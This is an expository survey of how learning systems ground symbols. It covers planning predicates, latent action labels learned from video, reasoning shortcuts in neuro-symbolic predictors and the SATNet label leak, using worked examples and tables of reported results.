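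The resulting plans moved the gap to the right cell about 90% of the time, but ignored most of the other tiles. The planner found no plans using symbols from an autoencoder with 13 bits. But 13 bits are too few to encode every arrangement of the puzzle, so the comparison favoured DeepSym.

Even a larger code that stored the gap and its neighbours perfectly would not be enough to solve the puzzle. When the gap moves from the corner to the middle of an edge, it gains two neighbours that the old code didn't record, so no rule can compute the new code from the old one and the action. This means the symbols can't meet the condition *a*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x′*), which a planner needs to predict a sequence of moves. Training rewarded the network for predicting one effect at a time, and it learned symbols for that task. Ahmetoglu and colleagues suggest that training on the effects of several steps might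 help.

### Predicates from a graph of blank states

DeepSym and Konidaris's robot both extract symbols from sensor data. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, used only the structure of the problem, with no sensor data. Their program receives a graph in which each node is a possible state, given only as an identifier with no description of the state. Each arrow is a possible move, labeled with its type of action.

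The program looks for a set of objects, predicates and action descriptions that would generate a graph of exactly this shape. More precisely, it needs a one-to-one matching *h* between the generated states and the observed ones, and a function *g* from the generated action labels to the observed ones. The description accounts for the graph if, for all states *n* and *n′* and every action label *a*,

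(*n*, *a*, *n′*) is a generated arrow if and only if (*h*(*n*), *g*(*a*), *h*(*n′*)) is an observed arrow

Bonet and Geffner use a constraint solver to do the search. They set low limits on the number of actions and predicates, and on how many objects each can involve, so that the solver finds a simple description. For Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi and a problem with a robot gripper, the graph of one small example was enough to learn a correct description that also applies to other examples. This worked for the Tower of Hanoi even though every move in its graph had the same label.

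Latplan did badly on the Tower of Hanoi, but it had to recognise the disks in pictures. Bonet and Geffner's program avoids noisy pictures and unstable codes because it starts with one identifier for each state, supplied by someone who had already decided which observations count as the same state.

The graph alone also can't determine what the predicates are about. The 8-puzzle has the same graph whether its tiles show digits or pieces of a photograph. Mirroring the puzzle and swapping the labels "left" and "right" also leaves the graph unchanged, so a predicate for the top left cell would fit the top right cell equally well. The program is in much the same position as the learner with the Chinese/Chinese dictionary.

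In *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2024) present a method that learns predicates from sequences of actions, without any states. Each action names the objects involved. The method proposes that certain actions affect a predicate and checks whether the sequences are consistent with this. For example, if picking up a block makes "holding" true and putting it down makes it false, no sequence can include picking up the same block twice without putting it down in between. They tested the method on standard problems, including the 8-puzzle, with hundreds of thousands of states and moves, and checked the learned descriptions on larger versions.

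The names of the objects give a program a lot of information, because they already divide the world into tiles or blocks. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) reduce this requirement in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*. For three kinds of partial information about actions and states, they prove when a program can learn a description equivalent to the true one. In all three, the program must still see some of the objects that each action involves.

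### When the list of actions changes

If the state symbols come from the actions, an agent with a new list of actions needs new symbols. Konidaris and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of skills for a robot in the same room. If its skills take it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If they make it follow the walls and stop at corners and doors, it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner".

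An agent without state symbols also depends on the list of action symbols it is given. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) describes an agent that was trained in the video game Minecraft and then tested in other simulators. In one of them, it had to find an injured person and carry them to a stretcher. The researchers wrote rules that translated its Minecraft actions into that simulator's actions, and it needed no further training there.

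They also found that the exact choice of rules made little difference. This is probably compatible with the thought experiment about shuffled codes, because the researchers presumably chose sensible translations, in which the action for walking forward still moved the agent forward. Rules that swapped left and right should still cause trouble. People who understood both lists had supplied the connection that a shuffle destroys.

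The agent in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) makes its decisions in an internal space of action representations, and a learned decoder turns each decision into a code from the simulator's current list of action codes. When the list changes, the agent updates the decoder and can keep the rest of what it has learned.

*Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents on shuffled action codes. An agent starts in one corner of a nine-by-nine room and has 50 steps to reach the opposite corner. It has five codes, for moving in the four directions and for staying put. The codes can be assigned to these actions in 5! = 120 ways, of which 108 are used for training and 12 for testing. The agent hasn't seen the test assignments in training, so it has to try the codes and remember what they do.

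The agent may not need to learn what all five codes do. If the walls just block its way, only two codes have any effect in the starting corner, and those two lead to the goal, so the agent can succeed without distinguishing the other three. The agent also starts with a fixed set of five options, whereas a system that learns from unlabelled video has to infer how many kinds of action there are.

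## Agents that learn action symbols from unlabelled video

A video of someone solving an 8-puzzle shows every move but doesn't list the possible moves. A system that learns from the video has to work out which changes are examples of the same action and how many actions there are. Latplan does this with a network called the action autoencoder, which takes the bits produced by the state autoencoder as input.

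The encoder takes the bits before and after a move and assigns the pair one of *A* labels. The decoder predicts the later bits from the earlier bits and the label, so the label only needs to supply what changed. There are far fewer labels than pairs of states, so many pairs must share a label, and training favours groupings that make the later bits easy to predict.

The designers choose *A*, the maximum number of labels the network can use. Asai and colleagues found that the prediction error never reaches zero if there are too few labels. When there are more than the network needs, it leaves some unused, and the researchers delete those after training.

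In the earliest version, a label's effect could depend on the state in complicated ways. The same label might make bit 17 true in one state and bit 40 false in another. Such labels are good enough for predicting moves, but an ordinary planner needs a fixed list of effects for each action. When Asai and colleagues translated the decoder into such lists, the files were too large for modern planners.

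The next version made the effects independent of the state. Each label has a number *e* for each bit, and after training the new value of the bit is true exactly when

*m*(old value) + *e* > 0

where *m* is an increasing function. Suppose *m*(false) is −1 and *m*(true) is 1. If *e* is 2, the bit becomes true whatever it was before. If *e* is −2, it becomes false, and if *e* is 0.5, it keeps its old value. No value of *e* can flip the bit both ways, because *m*(true) is greater than *m*(false). In rare cases training reverses *m* for some bit, and Latplan then has to split the action into separate versions.

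A label with a fixed effect covers fewer cases than an action a person would name. With one proposition for each piece in each cell, the four slides of the 8-puzzle need 192 labels, one for each case. In LightsOut, a person would name 25 actions, one for pressing each light. Each press flips between three and five lights. If each light has its own bit, every on/off pattern of those lights needs a separate label, so the 25 actions need 512 labels.

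The number of labels depends on how the bits describe the states. Asai and colleagues illustrate this with a cube whose corners are states and whose edges are moves. A well-chosen three-bit code needs only six labels, one for each direction along each axis. Their example of a badly chosen code, which assigns the same eight bit patterns to the corners at random, needs 18. Latplan therefore trains its bits and labels together, so that the bits can adapt to actions with fixed effects.

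### From bits to video frames

Latent action models use the same design on video. An inverse model *I* looks at a frame *x* and a later frame *x′* and infers a label *â*. A forward model *F* receives only the first frame and the label, and predicts the later frame:

*â* = *I*(*x*, *x′*)

*x̂′* = *F*(*x*, *â*)

loss = ‖*x′* − *x̂′*‖²

The loss is the squared error of the prediction. The label has to be much smaller than a frame, or the inverse model could pass the whole later frame through it. In some systems the label is one of a limited set of discrete codes, and in others a list of numbers that can take any value. Only the discrete codes are symbols in the strict sense.

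In 2023, Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang used this design to train agents with a method called LAPO. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) describes its three stages. LAPO first trains both models on video without action labels. It then uses the inverse model to label the whole video, and trains a policy, a network that chooses what to do next, to predict the expert's next label from the current frame. Finally, it uses a much smaller set of recordings that include the real commands to learn how to translate labels into commands.

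Genie and LAPA then applied the idea on a larger scale. Genie uses the labels to control a world model, a network that generates video of what happens after each action. LAPA uses them to train robots that follow written instructions. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAPA, when pre-trained only on human videos, did better than OpenVLA, a model trained on expert robot demonstrations with recorded actions.

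The newest systems are much larger. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, trained a world model on 44,711 hours of first-person video. They found that the model learned some physics even without labels, but argue that without them it learns too little about what actions cause. *OneLA* (2026) learned one set of labels for games, navigation, driving and robots from 1.79 million clips. In one test, a simple classifier trained to identify actions from the labels of first-person video scored 78 out of 100 on third-person video, compared with 68 for the best earlier method.

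*World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) uses a single pre-trained world model both to infer action labels and to generate video. The model can use a label extracted from a robot's movement to reproduce that movement in a new scene, with another robot or even a human hand. This suggests that the label's meaning doesn't depend on the particular picture, though the evidence consists of selected examples.

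### When a label means the same thing everywhere

A forward model can predict perfectly even when the meaning of its labels changes from state to state. Lachapelle gives the example of a robot that can move left or right. In one state, label 1 means "left" and label 2 means "right", and in another state the meanings are swapped. The forward model receives the current frame as well as the label, so it can learn both conventions and still predict the next frame correctly.

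Lachapelle sets out three requirements for useful labels. The same action in the same state must always get the same label (determinism). An action's label must not depend on the state (disentanglement). Two different actions must never share a label (informativeness). If all three hold, a table with one entry per label is enough to translate labels into commands. If a label's meaning changes from state to state, the translation must also take the state into account, which should require more labelled examples.

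Accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee that the labels meet these requirements. If nothing limits the size of a label, the inverse model can use the later frame as the label, and the forward model can output it unchanged, which gives no prediction error even though the label is only a picture. Labels can also carry no information if the expert always does the same thing in a given state. The forward model can then learn to predict the later frame from the current one and ignore the label, so the inverse model can give every action the same label.

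Lachapelle proves that the best possible solution meets all three requirements under four assumptions. If a small change in the current frame changes an action's result only slightly, and different actions always have different results, then each action has one definite label in each state. If the states where the expert takes a given action also form a single connected region, the action has the same label in all of them, because the inverse model's output has to vary smoothly with the frame and a discrete label can't change without a jump.

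The last assumption is that for any two actions, the regions where the expert takes them overlap. In the overlap, the forward model can reliably produce the right result only if the two actions have different labels. Because each label keeps its meaning, the two actions then have different labels everywhere. The theorem also requires at least as many labels as actions, and a training term that discourages uncertain labels. Lachapelle thinks the theorem helps explain why discrete labels work well in practice, but suspects that the usual method of making them discrete can allow the jumps that the proof excludes.

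The theorem doesn't cover the 8-puzzle. Its arrangements are discrete, so the states in which a player slides a tile up don't form a connected region. A network could therefore use one label for "up" in some arrangements and another in the rest. Walls cause a different problem. An agent in the top left corner of a room gets the same result from "left" as from "up", so no label that depends only on the frames can distinguish the two. *OneLA* treats the command and the observed movement separately because a command to go forward may do nothing when something is in the way.

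The proof also assumes that the current frame and the action completely determine the next frame. This holds for the pictures Latplan learns from, but not for video in which people walk past in the background.

### The label records the largest change

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied what happens when something other than the agent moves. They replaced the networks with linear functions, which they could analyse exactly, and assumed that each new frame is

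*x′* = *x* + *q* + *ε*

where *q* is the change that the agent causes and *ε* is every other change. If neither depends on the current frame, training minimises the average of

‖*BD*(*q* + *ε*) − (*q* + *ε*)‖²

The matrix *D* compresses the change into a label, and *B* expands the label back into a change. Learning the two matrices is the same problem as principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The loss depends only on the sum of the agent's changes and other changes, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

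For example, suppose a label holds a single number. The agent changes the picture in one direction with a variance of 1, and a passer-by changes it in another direction with a variance of 4. Training produces a label that records the passer-by's changes, because the average error is then 1, compared with 4 if the label recorded the agent's. On a selection-based theory of meaning, this isn't a mistake, because training selected the label for recording the largest change, whoever caused it.

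Sensor noise that is equally strong in every direction doesn't do this kind of harm, because it raises the error without changing which directions vary most. Larger labels help only to a point. In simulations where the other changes were twice as large as the agent's, the labels captured the other changes first, and labels of every size included them.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed data from experts. If the current frame partly determines what the expert does, the forward model can predict that part without the label, so the label encodes only the rest. In a video of someone who always solves the 8-puzzle the same way, the label encodes almost nothing. This is a milder version of Lachapelle's ignored label. Demonstrations by skilled people may therefore be worse for learning labels than clumsier, more varied behaviour.

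### Moving backgrounds

Nikulin and colleagues tested the problem in simulation with four bodies: a cheetah, a walker, a hopper and a humanoid. They recorded 5,000 expert runs for each. Videos played in the background, the camera shook, and the agent changed colour. They chose the hardest setting in which a policy trained on all the true actions could still match the expert, and set that policy's score to 1.

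Policies that used LAPO's labels did worse than simple policies that learned only from the few recordings with true actions. The discrete labels hurt performance even on clean video, where replacing them with continuous ones helped a great deal. The same change made almost no difference when the background moved.

Nikulin and colleagues then built an improved version called LAOM. It compares frames up to ten steps apart and predicts a compact description of the later frame instead of its pixels. It also trains on slightly shifted and rotated frames, and each label contains 8,192 numbers instead of 128. Together, these changes made the labels eight times better on a linear probe, which tests how accurately a simple formula can recover the true action from the label.

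The larger labels are less like action symbols, because they contain the action along with everything else that changes. Nikulin and colleagues explain that the inverse model can't tell actions from noise, so the best it can do is record every change. The frames were 64 by 64 pixels, so each label had two numbers for every pixel. LAOM roughly doubled LAPO's scores, but its policies were only slightly better than those that learned from the true actions alone.

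The large improvement came from using some true actions earlier. LAPO needs a few recordings with true actions at the end, to translate its labels. Nikulin and colleagues used the same recordings, about 2.5% of the data, while the system was still learning its labels, and trained it to predict the true actions from those labels. This raised the average score about fourfold, to 0.44. It also made smaller labels practical. Reducing them from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered the score by 16%, compared with 63% without true actions.

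These gains didn't carry over well to new bodies. When the system learned its labels from three of the bodies and then had to control the fourth, it did no better than a policy trained only on the fourth body's labelled recordings. This is a weakness in a method whose main attraction is that robots could learn from videos of people.

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined what LAPA's labels contain. They paired robot videos with altered copies in which a different robot makes the same movements. To produce each label, they showed the inverse model the original robot in the first frame and the replacement robot in the second. The forward model then drew something that looked like the replacement. If the label had recorded only the movement, it would have drawn the original robot in its new position. The match with the original robot's next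 frame was 7.3 decibels worse than in an ordinary prediction, while the match with the replacement's next frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than when the system saw the replacement in both frames.

LAPA's label thus included part of the picture, much as in Lachapelle's example of a label that copies the next frame. Lee and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in the linear case whenever the surroundings vary in every direction. The forward model isn't given the new surroundings, so it can get that information only from the label. This is why *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) calls accurate reconstruction weak evidence of control. It proposes testing whether labels predict what the agent can control and stay the same when the camera or background changes.

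### Remedies from 2026

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) presents one remedy, MaskLAM, which counts the forward model's prediction errors only on the agent's pixels, so the model is not rewarded for drawing the background. A ready-made program finds these pixels, starting from a box around the agent in the first frame. In simulations like those of Nikulin and colleagues, MaskLAM's policies earned 36% of the expert's score, compared with 8% for LAPO and 57% for a version of LAOM that used 128,000 true actions. On a set of robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, MaskLAM reached 83% of the expert's success rate, compared with 64% for LAPO and 78% for the version with true actions.

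The linear probe didn't predict these results well. In the first set of simulations, it recovered the true actions from MaskLAM's labels almost as accurately as from the labels of LAOM with true actions, but MaskLAM's policies did much worse. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that such indirect measures are suitable for rough screening but not for ranking similar models.

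*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-State LAM, a system that works without marking the agent. It compresses each frame into a short description and infers labels from pairs of descriptions. It learns descriptions that distinguish each frame from neighbouring frames of the same video. The agent's exact pose helps with this, but the background and the agent's colour don't, because they appear in all of those frames. The system lets a feature match anywhere in the picture so that objects that only change position don't stand out.

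The table gives results from Xie and colleagues' own tests with moving backgrounds. They measured the background's share by freezing either the background or the agent and checking how much the labels changed. The background's share is averaged over all four bodies, and the other two columns are for the hopper.

| Method | What people supply while the labels form | Background's share of the label's response | Error in recovering the true action | Score with 32 labelled runs |
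|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | Nothing | 76% | 16.55 | 0.07 |
| LAOM | Nothing | 40% | 2.70 | 0.11 |
| MaskLAM | The agent's outline | 19% | 2.41 | 0.15 |
| Agent-State LAM | Nothing | 9% | 1.14 | 0.37 |
| LAOM with true actions | 128,000 true actions | 25% | 0.78 | 0.36 |

Agent-State LAM did about as well on the hopper as the system trained with 128,000 true actions, but it was well behind on the walker, with 0.36 against 0.55. Nikulin and colleagues' claim, in the title of their paper, that learning with distractors requires supervision now looks too strong. But Agent-State LAM relies on the agent's pose being more distinctive from frame to frame than anything else in the video. Speeding up the background videos by up to 16 times didn't remove its advantage over LAOM, but a second person making equally distinctive movements would be a harder test.

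Results on real robot videos are less impressive. Xie and colleagues tried to recover the movement of the robot's hand from the labels on one widely used collection. The error, where zero is perfect, was 0.50 for Agent-State LAM's discrete labels and 0.33 for the continuous version, so making the labels discrete still loses information. A system that learned from true actions got 0.28 and 0.17, respectively. DreamDojo's continuous labels had an error of 0.63, though it was trained on videos of people, not robots. Wrist rotation and gripper commands remain hard to recover, perhaps because they barely change the picture.

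### Connecting labels to motor commands

A robot needs motor commands to move, and video doesn't contain them. A policy may learn from video that label 5 should come next, but even if the label is perfect, the system still has to learn which command produces the movement. LAPO learns this connection from its small labelled set. *OneLA* trains small networks on labelled recordings to convert each kind of control into its labels. Gao and colleagues reset the part of DreamDojo that takes the labels as input and retrain it on the commands of the robot they want to use. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its labels only from videos of people, but then trains its policy on robot demonstrations with recorded actions.

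Very few labelled examples would be needed if the learned labels met Lachapelle's requirements. A system that had learned a separate label for each of the four slides in the 8-puzzle would need only four examples to match them with "up", "down", "left" and "right". Labels learned in practice match actions less neatly. *LAFP* (2026) reports that studies consistently find a significant improvement in imitation when about 10% of the data include true actions.

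Instead of learning its own labels, a system could train an inverse model on the labelled recordings and use it to fill in the true actions everywhere else. Nikulin and colleagues tried this and found that it worked less well on new backgrounds than LAOM with the same true actions. The unlabelled video therefore contributes something, even when the true actions determine what the labels should record.

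Labels taken from recorded commands aren't parasitic in the way that human words would be, because the commands come with the robot's body, much like joystick codes. A robot could also collect the labelled set without help, by making random movements and recording each command with the frames before and after it. Taddeo and Floridi's robot FOTOC got its first meanings in a similar way. In practice, people usually steer the robot while it records, so they choose which movements it learns from, but they don't have to tell it what the movements mean.

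Providing the box that MaskLAM needs takes much less work than recording thousands of commands, but the box marks which part of the picture is the agent. Under the zero semantic commitment condition, that is a meaning supplied from outside, so the box conflicts with the condition more than the recorded commands do.

A system that learns action labels from video alone may be unable to tell whose actions the labels should represent. In a video of two people playing a bat-and-ball game, the labels could track either paddle, and more footage of the same kind wouldn't show which one the system is supposed to control. The system could find out in a few moves if it had a joystick.

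## Named concepts learned through fixed rules

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, people name the symbols and write the rules that use them, and a network learns from examples what the names refer to. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A network called the concept extractor turns an image into probabilities for named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a fixed set of rules turns the concepts into an answer, such as "stop". Training usually compares only the final answer with the correct one, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

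In the most common version, the probability of an answer *y* for an image *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*c* | *x*)

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts *c* for which the rules give the answer *y*. Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. The car may go only if both are absent, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

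Other versions handle uncertainty differently. Abductive learning, for example, works backwards from the correct answer to the concepts that would best explain it, and trains the network on those. But once the network's predictions of the concepts are certain, all the versions give the same answers.

### Flipping both inputs

The "exclusive or" of two bits, written *A* xor *B*, is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose each picture shows two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the network has to learn to read them from the xor alone. It could read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

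| True digits | Correct answer | Digits as the network reads them | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. More pictures would not help, because the table already covers all the cases. Training does not favour the correct reading either. If the network gives the two digits probabilities *a* and *b* of being 1, the probability that the answer is 1 is *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*. Replacing *a* with 1 − *a* and *b* with 1 − *b* leaves this unchanged, so the two readings always have the same loss.

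Swapping the symbols would be harmless if they had no names, but people chose the names "0" and "1" and may use them again in other rules. If someone replaces the rule with "*A* and *B*", the flipped network gives the wrong answer whenever the two digits are the same.

### A red light that is also a pedestrian

In the driving example, the network can use "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never use "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should. Marconato and colleagues then imagine reusing the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light if no pedestrian is present.

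| What is on the road | Symbols that are true | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle should | Emergency vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Goes, correctly | Go | Go |
| Red light | "Red light" | Stops, correctly | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | "Red light" | Stops, correctly | Stop | Go |
| Both | "Red light" | Stops, correctly | Stop | Go |

The new rule is right, and the vehicle follows it exactly, but it drives at pedestrians.

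A simple calculation shows how this can start. Suppose a picture contains only a pedestrian, and the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.1. The probability of "stop" is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. Raising "red light" by 0.01 would add 0.009 to this, while raising "pedestrian" by 0.01 would add only 0.004. Training therefore favors the symbol that already has the higher probability, even though it is the wrong one.

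Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gives correct answers by using concepts with unintended meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines it formally as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Marconato and colleagues relate it to Harnad's two abilities, discrimination and identification. The network discriminates well enough for its task but doesn't identify what it sees.

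The "red light" symbol is also a case of the disjunction problem. On a selection-based theory, it means "pedestrian or red light", because training rewarded both uses. Applying it to a pedestrian is therefore a mistake only by the standard of the English name that people gave it. That name is parasitic in Taddeo and Floridi's sense, but the network didn't acquire its English meaning.

Shortcuts don't always matter. Marconato and colleagues point out that a system with a shortcut can be just as accurate and follow its rules just as strictly as one without. Shortcuts cause harm when someone reuses the concepts or relies on them to explain the system's decisions. For example, if asked why it stopped for a pedestrian, the ordinary car would report a red light.

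### Counting the remappings

To count the shortcuts in a task, Marconato and colleagues ignore the pixels and look only at how the true concepts correspond to the learned ones. They assume that each picture determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. Let *β*(*g*) be the answer for the combination of concepts *g*. A remapping *α* replaces each true combination with the one the network reports. It preserves all the answers if

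*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*)

for every combination *g* in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of remappings that pass this test and that the network is able to learn, minus one for the correct reading.

If every combination occurs in training and the network can learn any remapping, each combination can turn into itself or any other with the same answer. A group of *n* combinations with the same answer therefore contributes a factor of *n*^*n* to the number of remappings. The xor task has two combinations for each answer, which gives 2² × 2² = 16 remappings and 15 shortcuts. In the driving task, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are 1 × 3³ = 27 remappings and 26 shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 823,542.

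For larger tasks, Marconato and colleagues describe a program called countrss, which estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network. It counts only shortcuts in which each true combination of concepts always becomes the same learned one, although a network can also divide probability among several. If the count is zero, a theorem still guarantees that any system that fits the answers as well as possible has learned the true concepts. The theorem requires the system to give its answer a lower probability when it divides probability among concepts that lead to different answers. The version that adds up probabilities meets this requirement.

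The number of shortcuts depends on four things, the first of which is the rules. If the answer is 2*A* + *B* for two bits *A* and *B*, each combination of bits gives a different answer, so there are no shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the answer is the last digit of the difference between two numbers, a network could read every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0, without changing any answer.

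In the 8-puzzle, the labels "tile" and "gap" are symmetric if the only rule is that a tile and the gap trade places in every move. A network could call the gap "tile" and all eight tiles "gap" without breaking that rule. Adding a rule that each picture has exactly one gap would prevent this.

The training data also matter. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns to read digits from their sums and sees only two examples, a 4 with a 5 (sum 9) and a 3 with a 2 (sum 5). It could get both sums right by reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Adding two more examples removes every shortcut. To get the sums right, the network must read 5 correctly in a pair of 5s (sum 10), and then 3 correctly in a 5 with a 3 (sum 8). The first two examples then determine the 4 and the 2.

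The remaining two factors are the training objective and the kind of network. If the network in the xor task has to read each digit separately, its reading of one digit can't depend on the other, which rules out every shortcut of the 15 except the one that flips both digits.

### Why correct answers put no limit on the error

Marconato and colleagues also present a theorem from 2024 on whether low error in the answers guarantees low error in the concepts. It measures how much the rules reveal by counting the combinations of concepts that each answer excludes and averaging over the answers in the data. In the driving task with two concepts, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one. If both answers are equally common, the average is 2. The highest possible average is 3, which occurs when every answer leaves only one combination.

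Whenever the average is below the maximum, some concept extractor has no error in its answers but unlimited error in its concepts. The proof measures concept error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true combination of concepts. For a picture of a pedestrian, the network can assign nearly all the probability to "red light" and still answer "stop". As the probability of "pedestrian" approaches zero, the concept error grows without limit.

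This describes what is possible rather than what training usually produces, and it assumes that the network can learn any function. A more encouraging result holds for tasks with *k* similar objects, such as the digits in a sum, if the same network reads each one separately. When all the objects have the same value, the rule must give a different answer for each value, as addition does (0 + 0 is not 1 + 1) and xor does not (0 xor 0 equals 1 xor 1). The concept error is then at most roughly the answer error raised to the power 1/*k*, up to a constant. This bound is still loose, since an answer error of 1% allows a concept error of around 10% with two digits and around 32% with four.

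### Correct counts, mislabelled cats

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, measured how often training ends in a shortcut. They put photographs of cats and birds in groups of four and told the network only how many cats were in each group. Their first experiment had six groups: two with one cat, two with two cats and two with three. These counts fit 9,216 different ways of labeling the 24 photographs.

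Gao and Jiang trained 96 networks in sets of four that shared the same photographs, counts and starting point. The networks in a set differed only in the directions in which training could change their predictions fastest. All 96 matched every count with high confidence, but 93 mislabelled at least one photograph. The four networks in every set learned four different labellings, and two networks from the same set typically labelled 10 of the 24 photographs differently.

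In the next experiment, Gao and Jiang trained the whole network on 1,024 photographs with each of two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam. Adam matched all 256 counts in all 32 runs, and SGD did so in 28 of 32. Whenever both succeeded from the same starting point, the two resulting networks had learned different labels, typically for 90 of the photographs. For comparison, Gao and Jiang also trained networks on the true labels. These did better on new photographs than every network that had matched the counts, and the gap grew by about one percentage point for each percent of the training photographs that a count-matching network had mislabelled.

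An engineer's choice of optimiser can therefore affect what "cat" refers to, even though the choice has nothing to do with cats. Early errors are also hard to undo. Any two labellings that match the counts differ in at least two photographs, because relabelling a cat as a bird requires relabelling some bird as a cat. To change a photograph's label, a network has to pass through a point where the old and new labels are equally likely, and at that point the probability that all its labels fit the counts is at most one half. Gao and Jiang prove that once this probability exceeds one half, their training method can't change any label, right or wrong, as long as its steps are small enough. They tried to change the labels in 288 continued runs, without success.

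Their last result shows that having zero shortcuts doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the true labels. They showed a network 256 photographs in pairs, some with two animals of the same kind and some mixed, and trained it on the number of cats in each pair. A pair with no cats or two cats reveals both labels, so only the true labels fit all the counts. But a mixed pair has one cat even if its labels are reversed, so if a network already favours the reversed labels, training on mixed pairs reinforces them. When the mixed pairs had a weight of 0.90 in training, all 96 runs learned the true labels. At 0.98, 25 runs reversed every label and stayed that way. The theorem about zero shortcuts applies to the best possible fit, which these runs never reached. The failure is visible in their answers, because they got the count wrong for every pair of the same kind.

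### SATNet and the leaked labels

*SATNet* (2019) is well known for claiming to learn symbols and rules together, but its result turned out to depend on labels supplied by accident. It introduced a network layer that learns logical rules from examples, whereas people write the rules for the systems above. Its most striking test was visual Sudoku, in which the system takes a board of 81 handwritten digits, with zeros for the empty cells, and outputs the solved board as numbers. After training on 9,000 boards, it solved 63.2% of new ones. The paper compared this with a "theoretical best" of 74.7%, the chance that a digit reader with 99.2% accuracy correctly reads all the given digits on an average board, which has 36.2 of them (0.992 to the power 36.2).

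Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found the flaw in the published code. Training compared the system's output with the solved board in all 81 cells, including those whose digits were given. The layer passes given digits through unchanged, so any error in those cells came from the part of the network that reads handwriting. The comparison therefore trained that part on the correct numeral for each picture. In effect, the system first learned to read digits from labels and then learned Sudoku.

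When Chang and colleagues left the given cells out of the comparison, the system solved no boards and read digits no better than chance. The change made no difference when the input was numbers instead of pictures. Even with the given cells included, 8 of their 10 runs failed, though later work traced these failures largely to small faults in the code.

This failure differs from a reasoning shortcut because the answers were also wrong without the leak. Ambiguity wasn't the cause either, since training failed even though the boards contained enough information to identify the numeral in each picture. A solved row contains each numeral once, so the numerals in the empty cells reveal which ones the given pictures must show, and comparing many boards would settle which picture is which.

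Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, made the first repair. They grouped the digit pictures by appearance, without labels, and about 95% ended up in the right group. The system then learned which group corresponds to which numeral while it learned the rules. The table gives their results, including those for the original SATNet with corrected code.

| System | Labels for the given digits | Boards solved | Given digits read correctly |
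|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet with the leak | Yes, by accident | 66.5% | 99.0% |
| SATNet without the leak | No | 0% | 11.6% |
| Topan and colleagues' version | No | 64.8% | 98.9% |

The repair depends on digits of the same kind looking alike. It failed when fewer than about 88% of the pictures were in the right group, which happened in 4 of 10 sorting attempts. Someone also had to tell the program how many groups to look for.

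Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer*, did not use the sorting step. Their network passes its estimates for all 81 cells through the same layers repeatedly. Without labels for the given digits, it solved 93.5% of the boards, and 75.6% of a harder set on which Topan and colleagues' version solved none. The 93.5% is well above the "theoretical best", which assumed that a single misread digit spoils the board. A system that considers the whole board can detect a misread digit, for instance when a row seems to contain two sevens.

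*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that, unlike Yang and colleagues' network, learns an explicit list of constraints, which it passes to an exact solver. Like that network, it learns without labels for the given digits. People can inspect the constraints and add others. When the boards were given as numbers, the system solved every hard puzzle in the test.

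### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to label the concepts in some of the training pictures. This can remove every shortcut, but in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. A vision-language model could do the labelling more cheaply, though Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which such models misjudged even basic visual concepts.

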